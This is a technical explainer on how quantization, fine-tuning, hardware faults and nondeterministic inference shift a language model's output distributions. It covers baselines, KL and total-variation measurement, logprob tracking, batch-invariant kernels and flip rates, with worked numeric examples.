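# How quantization, fine-tuning and hardware faults change a deployed model's outputs, and what monitoring can detect

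## Output distributions and the changes that follow validation

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Before relying on a model, an operator usually validates it by running it on test questions and deciding whether the answers are good enough. The system that users get often differs slightly from the one that passed. To save memory and time, the operator may quantize the model, which means storing or computing its numbers with fewer bits. The operator may also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on new data. And the machines that run the model can make errors in computation without any warning. All three change the probabilities and therefore the text, sometimes too little to change any benchmark score.

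### From a prompt to a sampled token

The network's layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers, and the last layer turns that list into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The output distribution is the full list of $p_i$ for a given prompt and the text generated so far. Only differences between logits affect the $p_i$, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged. The temperature $T$ is a positive number that whoever sends the request can usually set.

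For example, a vocabulary might have three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2.0, 1.9 and 0. At $T = 1$ the exponentials are 7.389, 6.686 and 1, which sum to 15.075, so the probabilities are about 0.490, 0.444 and 0.066. A temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.431, 0.410 and 0.159, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to 0.544, 0.446 and 0.010. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 1. In that limit the software outputs the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding.

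At higher temperatures, the software draws a token at random according to the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model receives the prompt "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Drawing "the" instead of "all" gives the model a different text to continue, which affects every later distribution. One changed token early in an answer can therefore lead to a completely different answer, even if the two models would agree almost perfectly on any text they both received.

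For that reason, comparing two long outputs is a poor way to judge how far apart two models are. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) instead feeds both models the same fixed text, a method known as teacher forcing, and compares their distributions at each position. This comparison requires token probabilities, which some providers return with the text as logarithms (logprobs) and others don't return at all.

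### What validation covers

Validation shows that a model gave acceptable outputs on the tested prompts with particular weights, precision, software and hardware. Two programs that load identical weights generally return different logits, because computers round the result of each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum.

In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights, on 500 questions and recorded the logits for the first token of each answer. Their reference was a 32-bit run in Hugging Face Transformers, a software library. Switching to FP16, a 16-bit number format, changed the most probable token on 0.6 percent of prompts. BF16, another 16-bit format that keeps fewer significant digits, changed it on 1.8 percent, and rounding the weights to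 8 bits changed it on 4.4 percent. Switching from Transformers to vLLM, an engine built for serving many users, while staying in BF16 shifted the probabilities slightly more than switching from 32 bits to BF16 did.

The largest effect came from switching the implementation of attention, which few people would think of as a change to the model. Attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a text to one another, has several algebraically equivalent implementations. Two of them always gave the same most probable token in 32-bit arithmetic, but gave different ones on 8.0 percent of prompts in BF16, because one rounds an intermediate matrix that the other keeps at higher precision. These figures come from one model, one GPU and short prompts, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems, but the cause (rounding at different places) is general.

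Hardware can also change a model's outputs, even when it works as designed. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared 87,840 models that ran on every platform under test and found that outputs deviated from the baseline for 0.2 percent of them on AMD accelerators and 0.4 percent on Intel's. A label such as "8-bit" does not fully specify a model either. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports that two 8-bit builds of an image classifier, made by the same recipe, disagreed on 3.44 percent of images. The builds differed only in the 256 sample inputs that the software used to choose its rounding scales. This result is for an image classifier, but language-model recipes that use sample data also require a choice of sample.

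The reference model is therefore the exact weights, precision and software used in validation, and a careful record also names the hardware. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government bodies, advises that test conditions reflect conditions of use as far as is practical. Its examples are prompt format, interaction style and task complexity. Given Wu and Xu's numbers, precision and serving engine belong on that list. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the American standards institute's call for comments on its own draft, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge.

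Validation tests a model on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, so even a perfect result covers only a small part of what engineers sometimes informally call the model's "probability landscape", meaning its output distributions over all prompts. An operator who changes the model has to ask how its outputs changed on the untested prompts. Logprobs vary between identical requests even when nobody changes the model, so the operator must also check whether any difference exceeds this run-to-run variation.

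### What quantization, fine-tuning and hardware faults alter

Quantization changes the weights once, before deployment. A simple scheme rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size $s$, so nearly every weight changes, but none by more than $s/2$. The quantized weights are then as fixed as the originals, and every machine that loads them uses the same values.

Rounding errors are undirected, and their effect on the outputs resembles noise. Felicio compared standard compression methods with random noise in the weights. For the same overall disturbance, compression shifted the gap between the two leading tokens by 0.915 to 1.005 times as much as the noise did. When the gap was already small, compression narrowed it about as often as it widened it.

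Fine-tuning also moves the weights, but here training chooses the direction. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, write a small change of weights as

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 + \epsilon h$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the old weights, $h$ for a direction of length one and $\epsilon$ for the size of the step. Under quantization, $h$ is whatever the rounding left behind. Under fine-tuning, it is a direction that reduced the model's error on the new data, so a step of the same size can do far more to particular behaviours. Instruction tuning, in which developers continue training a text predictor on instructions paired with suitable responses, makes it much better at answering questions. LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The original weight file can then pass a checksum while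 the outputs have changed. Regularities that hold for compression need not hold here. Felicio did not test fine-tuning in general and writes that it "must be checked, not assumed".

A hardware fault makes some computations on some machines return wrong numbers, without changing the master copy of the weights. A soft error is a transient error, usually a flipped bit, that leaves the device undamaged. Silent data corruption is any hardware error that yields a wrong result without a warning, whether it happens once or recurs on a defective chip. The size of the error depends heavily on which bit flips. In BF16, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, while flipping the leading bit of its exponent gives about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

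Because the fault is in particular machines, a single output distribution no longer describes the model. An endpoint (one address at which a provider serves one named model) may return an output from the validated distribution on one request and from a corrupted one on the next. Developers with access to the machines can look for such faults directly, but customers who can only query the endpoint cannot. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes comparing fast implementations of important operations with a plain reference version, and checking new hardware for data corruption by examining spikes in the training error and its gradients.

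Outputs can also change when the weights are intact and every chip works. A provider may edit the system prompt (the instructions it places before each user's text) or send requests to a misconfigured server. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Measuring how far the outputs have moved

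Suppose a change from any source raises the logit of token B in the earlier example by 0.2 and leaves the other two logits unchanged.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.490 | 2.0 | 0.446 |
| B | 1.9 | 0.444 | 2.1 | 0.493 |
| C | 0 | 0.066 | 0 | 0.060 |

B overtakes A, so greedy decoding now outputs a different token. Wu and Xu prove that the most probable token stays the same as long as the spread of the logit changes (the largest minus the smallest) is below the gap between the two largest logits. Here the spread is 0.2, which exceeds the gap of 0.1. In their measurements, for every 16-bit configuration except the one that rounds the attention matrix, the top token changed only among the 39 of 500 prompts with a gap below 0.25.

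The usual summary of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. With $p$ the reference distribution and $q$ the new one, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

in units called nats. It is zero only when the distributions are equal. In the example the three terms are about 0.046, −0.047 and 0.006, and they sum to roughly 0.005 nats, a small number for a change that redirects the whole answer. KL is small here because it grows with the square of a small disturbance. Had B's logit risen by 0.02 instead of 0.2, KL would have been about a hundred times smaller.

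Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

This is about 0.050 in the example, which means that no token, and no set of tokens, has gained or lost more than five percentage points. Total variation grows in proportion to a small disturbance, and that makes it easier to read. Across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models, Felicio found that the share of positions at which the top token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation. (Felicio calls these changes flips, a word that has a narrower meaning below.)

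KL has no such fixed relation to the share of changed tokens, because reports average it over tokens. An average of 0.01 nats may come from two positions at 0.01 each or from one at 0.02 and one at zero, and the first case tends to change more tokens. On school mathematics problems, where the model is nearly certain of most tokens, a few positions account for most of the divergence, so the same KL means fewer changed tokens than on ordinary prose. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models across different models and texts. In 11 percent of pairs, KL was lower for the copy that changed more tokens, compared with 1 percent for total variation. Within a single model and text, KL ranked the copies by changed tokens almost perfectly.

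KL is also asymmetric. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to one in a million, KL is about 0.08 nats, but if it rises from one in a million to 0.01, KL is only about 0.01 nats. In its usual direction, KL therefore gives little weight to outputs that used to be practically impossible. Total variation is 0.01 in both cases.

Perplexity can be calculated from one model alone. It is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of an existing text, and lower is better. It leaves out the probabilities of tokens that did not occur, and gains at some positions can cancel losses at others, as Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. Suppose two positions have the distributions in the table, and the text continues with A at one and B at the other. The change lowers the probability of A and raises that of B, and perplexity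 improves slightly, from about 2.14 to 2.13, although the model's top token has changed at both positions.

Dutta and colleagues define a flip as a test item whose answer changes from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Accuracy can stay the same even when there are many flips. If a model gets six items out of a hundred wrong that it used to get right, and six others right that it used to get wrong, its score is unchanged but its flip rate is 12 percent. The measure needs items with a known right answer, and it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. A change from A to B is a flip if A or B is correct, but not if C is correct, even though a user would see a different answer. The flip rate also leaves out changes in probability that don't change the answer.

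Neither KL nor total variation shows whether a change is for the better. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues tested 28 quantized copies of one model and 41 of another in *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026). Over each full set, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the copies closest to the original, which an operator would normally choose between, the correlations were 0.00 and a statistically insignificant −0.24. KL among these copies still tended to rise with the number of items that switched between correct and incorrect, but it was a poor guide to the direction of the switches. Felicio compared two methods of deleting weights from the same model, matched at a KL of 0.10 nats on mathematics problems and with nearly the same share of changed tokens. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

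Very small KL values may be artefacts of the calculation. As the three terms above show, KL is a small remainder after larger terms cancel, and rounding errors in those terms can be larger than KL itself. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, found that standard formulas return noise, including negative values, once the true divergence is near or below the rounding error of the number format, about $5 \times 10^{-4}$ in FP16 and $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. The divergence that Wu and Xu measured between their FP16 and 32-bit runs was about $10^{-5}$, far too small to compute in FP16. Setting negative results to zero, as is usually advised, leaves the errors in the positive results. Yang and colleagues propose computing the divergence from the logits with a formula that avoids the cancellation, because a calculation that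 starts from rounded logprobs inherits their errors at any precision.

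## Recording a baseline and its run-to-run variation

To tell whether a model's outputs have changed, an operator needs a baseline, which is a record of the outputs at validation and of how much they vary when nobody changes anything. Outputs can vary even when the request is very simple. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, and the log probabilities it returned fluctuated around an average.

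### Why identical requests return different logprobs

Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Three numbers are enough to show it:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, the first addition rounds away the 0.1 because a floating-point number stores only a fixed number of significant digits. Sums inside a language model are rarely this extreme, but every logit depends on a large number of them.

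Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order of additions would differ between two identical requests. The software that computes a language model's outputs almost never adds numbers in the order in which GPU cores finish their work, and a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times returns exactly the same bits each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) therefore rejects, for language models, the popular explanation that the order differs because cores finish unpredictably.

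The number of requests that the server handles together, called the batch size, varies with how many other people are using the server at that moment. With a large batch, a kernel (a program that carries out one operation on the GPU) can give each core whole sums to compute. With a small batch, this would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial results. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding errors. No content from other people's requests leaks into the answer.

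Other details of how a server processes requests have the same effect. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists several. A server may process a long prompt in one piece or in chunks, and it may reuse intermediate results stored from an earlier request that began with the same text. It also uses different computations for reading many tokens at once (prefill) and for generating one token at a time (decode), so the logits at one position can depend on whether the preceding text arrived as a prompt or came from the model. Chauvin and colleagues point out that commercial providers also send successive requests to different GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that the number of GPUs sharing one copy of the model matters too.

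### How large the variation is

Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 distinct completions. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities behind such splits. They ran each test question 50 times on a single GPU in BF16, filling the rest of the batch with other randomly chosen questions, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most probable tokens at each position. About 90 percent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percent between runs, while roughly 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percent. The variation grew with batch size but was similar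 on four kinds of hardware and for models from 270 million to 12 billion weights. They regard one GPU as the best case, since spreading a model over several is likely to add variation.

Nearly all of the movement was in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, although the logits varied by about the same amount everywhere. The softmax function accounts for this. If one logit $z_i$ shifts by a small amount $\delta$, then

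$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i(1-p_i)\,\delta \qquad\qquad \Delta \ln p_i \approx (1-p_i)\,\delta$$

Between runs, a token's probability changes little when it is near 0 or 1, but its logprob changes little only when the probability is near 1. An unlikely token's logprob is therefore noisy even though its probability is steady. An operator who plans to compare logprobs later should measure the variation in logprobs as well as in probabilities.

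### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to write kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. The model's long sums occur in normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. For the first two, the kernel can always divide the work the same way, leaving some cores idle when the batch is small. Attention is harder because it sums over all earlier tokens, and with a long text the kernel has to split that sum. Dividing 1,000 tokens evenly among four cores gives parts of 250, but dividing them among five gives parts of 200. The batch-invariant kernel instead fixes the size of the parts, for example at 256, with a last part of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

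Batch-invariant kernels are slower than the default ones. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the default kernels, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement to attention. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for SGLang, an open-source serving engine, and recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

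Estimates for single kernels vary more. Thinking Machines Lab put the speed loss for matrix multiplication at about 20 percent, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured 63 percent for the same lab's kernel on matrices from an eight-billion-weight Llama model. They also found that one request can slow the rest of its batch, because they share kernels. When one of eleven requests needed deterministic output, total throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their system generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, recomputes them in groups of fixed shape, and discards any that differ, so the slowdown depends on how many requests need reproducible text. The lowest figure, an added delay of about 1.8 percent, comes from *EigenAI* (2026) and is the developers' own measurement.

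Support for deterministic inference in serving software has widened but is still incomplete. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature that an operator turns on with one environment variable. It runs on some AMD and Intel hardware and on NVIDIA GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher, whereas an earlier version of vLLM required 9.0. A vLLM plugin adds support for some of Huawei's Ascend processors. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documents a similar switch that works with three attention implementations. It also describes tests that count how many different outputs one prompt produces.

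Qin and colleagues checked whether these modes return bit-for-bit identical logits. The table shows how many of the compared pairs of logit vectors matched. FA3 and Triton are implementations of attention.

| Engine and mode | Model | Different batches | Different prompt chunks | Prefill against decode | Cache reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default (FA3) | Llama 3.1 8B | 177/296 | 49/90 | 53/384 | 3/14 |
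| vLLM, batch-invariant (FA3) | Llama 3.1 8B | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| SGLang, deterministic (Triton) | Llama 3.1 8B | 296/296 | 90/90 | 3/384 | 13/14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant (FA3) | Gemma 3 4B | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
| SGLang, deterministic (FA3) | Gemma 3 4B | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |

Gemma 3 is missing from vLLM's list of tested models, so its failures don't contradict the documentation. But Qin and colleagues could still run it in batch-invariant mode, and an operator who did so might wrongly assume that the variation was gone. It is safer to test the exact model and settings in use. Qin and colleagues' own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models, though it is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

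A deterministic mode uses different kernels from the default mode, so it will generally give slightly different logits. A baseline recorded in one mode should not be used as the reference for a deployment in the other. A deterministic engine can also return the same wrong logits every time.

### Recording the baseline

The operator first records the configuration, starting with a cryptographic hash of every weight file, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. This includes LoRA matrices, which are often stored in separate files. The operator also records the number format, any quantization recipe, the engine and library versions, the attention implementation, the launch options, the system prompt, and the type and number of GPUs. Qin and colleagues define a fixed configuration as the weights, the number formats and every aspect of platform and implementation that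 can affect a value. By that definition, a routine software upgrade creates a new configuration.

The next step is to choose the prompts and keep them fixed. Storing them as token IDs prevents a change in the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) from altering them unnoticed. Some prompts should come from the validation set. Others should be ones where the model gives two or more tokens similar probabilities, because a small shift in the logits barely changes a probability that is close to 0 or 1.

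Runs can be compared at later positions in an answer only if the preceding text is the same in every run. Fu and colleagues stopped each comparison at the first token where any run diverged. Teacher forcing (feeding the model a fixed answer) gives many more usable positions, but it processes the answer in prefill, while the tokens users receive are generated in decode. In vLLM's default mode, prefill and decode gave identical logits at only 53 of 384 positions. The operator should therefore use the same method for the baseline and every later check, and measure the difference between prefill and decode separately.

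The operator then repeats the requests under realistic load. On an idle server, every repeat may run alone in its batch and return exactly the same logprobs, making the variation look like zero. To avoid this, Chauvin and colleagues shuffled 16 test prompts together with 48 prompts from a collection of real conversations. For a production system, the best load is probably the operator's own recorded traffic, at quiet and busy times and on every machine. Keeping each machine's results separate helps prevent a fault on a few servers, like the faults that affected Claude in 2025, from becoming part of the baseline.

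Fu and colleagues measure the spread over $N$ runs in two ways. For token $j$, with probability $p_{j,i}$ in run $i$ and average $\bar p_j$, these are the standard deviation and the range:

$$\sigma_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_{j,i}-\bar p_j)^2} \qquad\qquad R_j = \max_i p_{j,i} - \min_i p_{j,i}$$

The same formulas work for logprobs. With $N$ runs, the standard error of $\sigma_j$ is about $\sigma_j/\sqrt{2(N-1)}$, which is 10 percent of $\sigma_j$ for 50 runs and 24 percent for 10. This approximation works well when the logprobs are roughly normally distributed, but they may cluster around a few values because a server that repeats the same batch shapes repeats the same rounding errors. The range tends to grow with $N$, so ranges are comparable only when they come from the same number of runs.

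Suppose a token's logprob has a standard deviation of 0.02 over 50 baseline requests. A single later reading 0.02 below the baseline average is unremarkable, but if the average of 50 later readings is 0.02 lower, the difference is five times its standard error of $0.02\sqrt{2/50} = 0.004$. This calculation assumes the readings are independent, which they aren't if all 50 come from the same busy minute, so the operator should spread them over hours or days. Logprob tracking, Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring method, uses averages of this kind.

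### Full logits, top-k logprobs or text

What an operator can store depends on access to the server.

| Stored output | What it allows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | Exact KL and total variation at every position | Needs control of the server and much storage |
| Top-k logprobs | Comparison of the most probable tokens | Omits the rest of the vocabulary |
| Text alone | Comparison of chosen tokens and answers | Hides changes that leave the chosen token the same |

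Full logits are the best choice where available, because the operator can calculate any other measure from them later. For a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, they take about 0.6 megabytes per position in 32-bit format, or about 10 gigabytes for 16,384 positions.

Top-k logprobs cover only the $k$ most probable tokens. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return them, with $k$ between 5 and 20. The list can differ between identical requests because a token near the cut-off may drop out. Chauvin and colleagues give a missing token the lowest logprob in that response, since its true value cannot be higher. The operator cannot compute an exact KL from such data, but if both responses list the same tokens, treating all the others as one combined token gives a lower bound.

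Text is available from every endpoint, but it provides much less information. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under load, with 512 tokens of output each. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched in sequence after it. The number of differing tokens therefore depends mostly on how early the first difference occurs. An operator who has only text should record where that difference occurs and how often each alternative token appears there.

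### Computing KL divergence without numerical errors

An operator with access to full logits feeds the same tokens to the reference model and the changed model, and computes the KL divergence at each position over the whole vocabulary. The individual values are worth keeping along with their average. Because KL is never negative, run-to-run variation gives even an unchanged model a positive average, however many positions are included. The operator should therefore also compute KL between pairs of baseline runs, and treat a later value as evidence of a change only if it is clearly larger than the baseline values.

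Low-precision arithmetic can corrupt this calculation when the models are close. Yang and colleagues ran a small Qwen model and quantized copies of it in FP16 and compared them on 16,384 tokens. For two nearly lossless 8-bit copies, PyTorch's standard function, `F.kl_div`, understated the mean KL by 19.0 and 4.4 percent and returned negative values for 30.2 and 12.3 percent of tokens. With its "mean" setting, the function returned exactly zero for both copies because the average was too small for FP16 to represent.

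Repairing `F.kl_div` does not solve the problem, because about 38 percent of the softmax probabilities had already become zero in FP16 and others had lost digits. When Yang and colleagues gave the same rounded probabilities to a version of the function that made no avoidable errors of its own, it still overstated the means by 16.5 and 4.4 percent.

Their correction starts from the logits instead. Let $a_j$ be the reference logits, $c_j$ the changed ones, $q_j$ the softmax of $c_j$ in 64-bit arithmetic, and $r$ the token with the largest $c_j$. The calculation has four steps:

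$$\delta_j = (a_j - c_j) - (a_r - c_r)$$

$$\Delta = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_j q_j\,(e^{\delta_j} - 1)\Big)$$

$$w_j = \delta_j - \Delta$$

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_j q_j\,\big(w_j e^{w_j} - (e^{w_j} - 1)\big)$$

Here $p_j$ is the reference probability and $w_j$ equals $\ln(p_j/q_j)$, computed from differences between logits, which stay accurate when the two models are close. The extra terms $q_j(e^{w_j}-1)$ sum to zero, so the total is still the KL divergence, and each term of the last sum is now zero or positive. In the three-token example from the previous section, the usual formula adds 0.046, −0.047 and 0.006. The corrected one adds about 0.0021, 0.0026 and 0.0003, which gives the same total of 0.005 without cancellation. In code, $e^x - 1$ and $\ln(1+x)$ need the library functions `expm1` and `log1p`, which stay accurate for small $x$. For $w_j$ near zero, Yang and colleagues replace the bracket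 with its series, which begins $w_j^2/2 + w_j^3/3$.

This method agreed with a 64-bit reference calculation for every token and every quantized copy, whether the models ran in FP16 or 32-bit arithmetic. An operator with stored logits can also use the usual formula, which is accurate enough for divergences of this size if the logits are converted to 64 bits before the softmax.

Yang and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between two ways of running an unchanged model, step-by-step decoding and a single pass over the full text. It was $8.1 \times 10^{-11}$ nats in 32-bit arithmetic, $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ in FP16 and $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ in BF16. Quantizing any one layer of the Qwen model to 8 bits produced a divergence between $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2.6 \times 10^{-4}$. An operator who compares two copies of a model in BF16, decoding with one and running a full pass with the other,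 could therefore measure a larger difference from the method than from quantizing a layer.

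## Testing a quantized copy against the original

After recording the baseline and its run-to-run variation, an operator can measure how much further quantization changes the outputs. Operators have a strong incentive to quantize. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026), a copy of Qwen3-32B quantized to about five bits per weight ran on one GPU instead of the two that the 16-bit original needed, and produced almost three times as many tokens per second per GPU. The copy scored as well as the original on benchmarks, but its outputs may still differ, depending on where the rounding errors fall.

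### Rounding to a grid

A quantizer divides the weights into groups, often of 128, and gives each group its own scale $s$. In a symmetric 4-bit scheme it replaces every weight $w_i$ with a whole number $k_i$ from −7 to 7. When the model runs, the software multiplies that number by the scale to get an approximate weight $\hat w_i$:

$$s = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{7} \qquad\qquad k_i = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right) \qquad\qquad \hat w_i = s\,k_i$$

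In the group of four weights (0.12, −0.50, 0.31, 0.07), the largest magnitude is 0.5, so the scale is 0.5/7, or about 0.0714. Dividing by the scale gives 1.68, −7, 4.34 and 0.98, which round to 2, −7, 4 and 1. Multiplying these integers by the scale gives the approximate weights (0.143, −0.5, 0.286, 0.071).

The same quantization errors can change a layer's output a lot for one prompt and very little for another. A layer multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the results. For the input (1, 0, −1, 0), the original weights give 0.12 − 0.31 = −0.19 and the quantized weights give 0.143 − 0.286 = −0.143. The first weight is 0.023 too large and the third is 0.024 too small, and these errors add up because the input subtracts the third weight. For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the errors nearly cancel, and the output changes only from 0.43 to 0.429.

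Each group has its own scale because one large weight makes the grid coarser for every weight that shares its scale. If the group also contained a weight of 3.5, the scale would be 0.5, the four weights would become (0, −0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output for the first input would be −0.5. Smaller groups confine this effect to fewer weights but need more scales. One 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds 0.125 bits per weight, so a symmetric "4-bit" model uses 4.125 bits per weight.

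An asymmetric grid also stores a zero-point, a whole number that shifts the grid so that it covers only the range the weights occupy. The four weights span 0.81, and sixteen levels across that span are 0.054 apart instead of 0.0714. The output for the first input is then −0.216, and the error has shrunk from 0.047 to 0.026. Helcig and colleagues derive the general rule. If the weights lie between $L$ and $U$, and $M$ is the larger of $|L|$ and $|U|$, they define

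$$\gamma = \frac{2M}{U-L}$$

With the same number of levels, a symmetric grid has steps $\gamma$ times as wide as those of an asymmetric grid. Rounding errors are spread roughly evenly over a step of width $\Delta$, so their variance is about $\Delta^2/12$, and the symmetric grid's error variance is $\gamma^2$ times as large. For weights between −0.8 and 1.2, the symmetric grid has to cover −1.2 to 1.2, so $\gamma$ is 2.4/2.0 = 1.2 and the error variance is 44 percent higher.

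Popular quantization methods produce less error than rounding each weight independently. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for earlier errors, using sample text to estimate which errors matter. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that multiply large inputs, and rescales them so that rounding them causes less error.

### What can be quantized, and in which formats

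Weights are the same for every request, so an operator can inspect their rounding errors before deployment. Activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, exist only while the model runs, so the software has to round them during the request, and the error depends on the prompt. The software can also round the KV cache, which stores the keys and values that attention computed for earlier tokens. An error there can affect every later token that attends to the stored one, so a short test prompt is less likely to reveal it.

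Engineers abbreviate these combinations, so W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4KV4 means 4-bit weights, activations and key-value cache. Integer formats such as INT4 and INT8 have evenly spaced levels. Floating-point formats such as FP8 and NVIDIA's NVFP4 place their levels closer together near zero, where most weights are. NVFP4 stores a scale for each group of only 16 weights, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. llama.cpp, an open-source engine popular on personal computers, has its own formats, from Q8_0 at 8 bits down to Q2_K at 2.

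Some recipes also give each layer its own precision. Helcig and colleagues allowed each layer 2 to 8 bits. For Qwen3-8B, their search assigned 8 bits to the most sensitive attention matrices and 4 or 5 to most of the large feed-forward layers, for an average of 5.70 bits.

The number of bits is a poor guide to how much quantization will change a model's outputs. Dutta and colleagues tested LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant, two methods that use 8 bits for both weights and activations, on the chat model Yi-34B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 1.6 percent of the originally correct answers changed with LLM.int8(), compared with 36.4 percent with SmoothQuant. They ran the two methods in different software, which may account for part of the gap.

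### Why near-tied tokens change first

Quantizing a layer's weights from $W$ to $\hat W$ changes its output for an input $x$ by $(\hat W - W)x$. The next layer receives this error and adds its own, so by the end every logit has moved a little. The most probable token changes only if the runner-up gains on it by more than the original gap between their logits.

Suppose quantization shifts the gap between the two leading logits by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the gap is 0.1, so that the two tokens split the probability 52 to 48, their order reverses 31 percent of the time. If the gap is 1, a split of 73 to 27, their order reverses less than once in a million times.

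The KL divergence is also largest where the model is undecided. If $\delta_i$ is the change in the logit of token $i$, then for small changes

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)$$

where the variance weights each token by its original probability $p_i$. With two equally likely tokens, raising one logit by 0.2 gives a KL of 0.005 nats. If one token has a probability of 0.99, the same shift gives 0.0002.

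*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) compared a 3-bit copy of a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model with the original on identical text. The KL at a position had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original's entropy there. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. The correlation shows where the outputs will differ, but it doesn't show that rounding damages uncertain positions in particular, because by the formula above, a strong correlation would appear even if quantization disturbed all logits equally.

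### Flips

Dutta and colleagues introduced the flip measure in 2024, when they compared six quantization schemes with 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of the answers flipped between correct and incorrect. Only one scheme, GPTQ with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, had a negligible number of flips.

Quantization corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils, even though a correct answer to a four-choice question can go wrong in three ways and a wrong one can become right in only one. Wrong answers change more easily because they tend to be closer to ties. Dutta and colleagues measured the gap in probability between a model's top two options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.758 when the answer was correct and 0.434 when it was wrong. A 4-bit copy changed 5.0 percent of the correct answers and 13.2 percent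 of the wrong ones.

On a test of 1,000 questions of which the original gets 600 right, those rates mean that the copy loses 30 correct answers and changes 53 wrong ones. If 40 percent of the changed wrong answers become correct (chance would give 33 percent, and the true figure is typically higher), the copy gains 21 correct answers. Its accuracy falls from 60.0 to 59.1 percent, although 51 answers have flipped between right and wrong.

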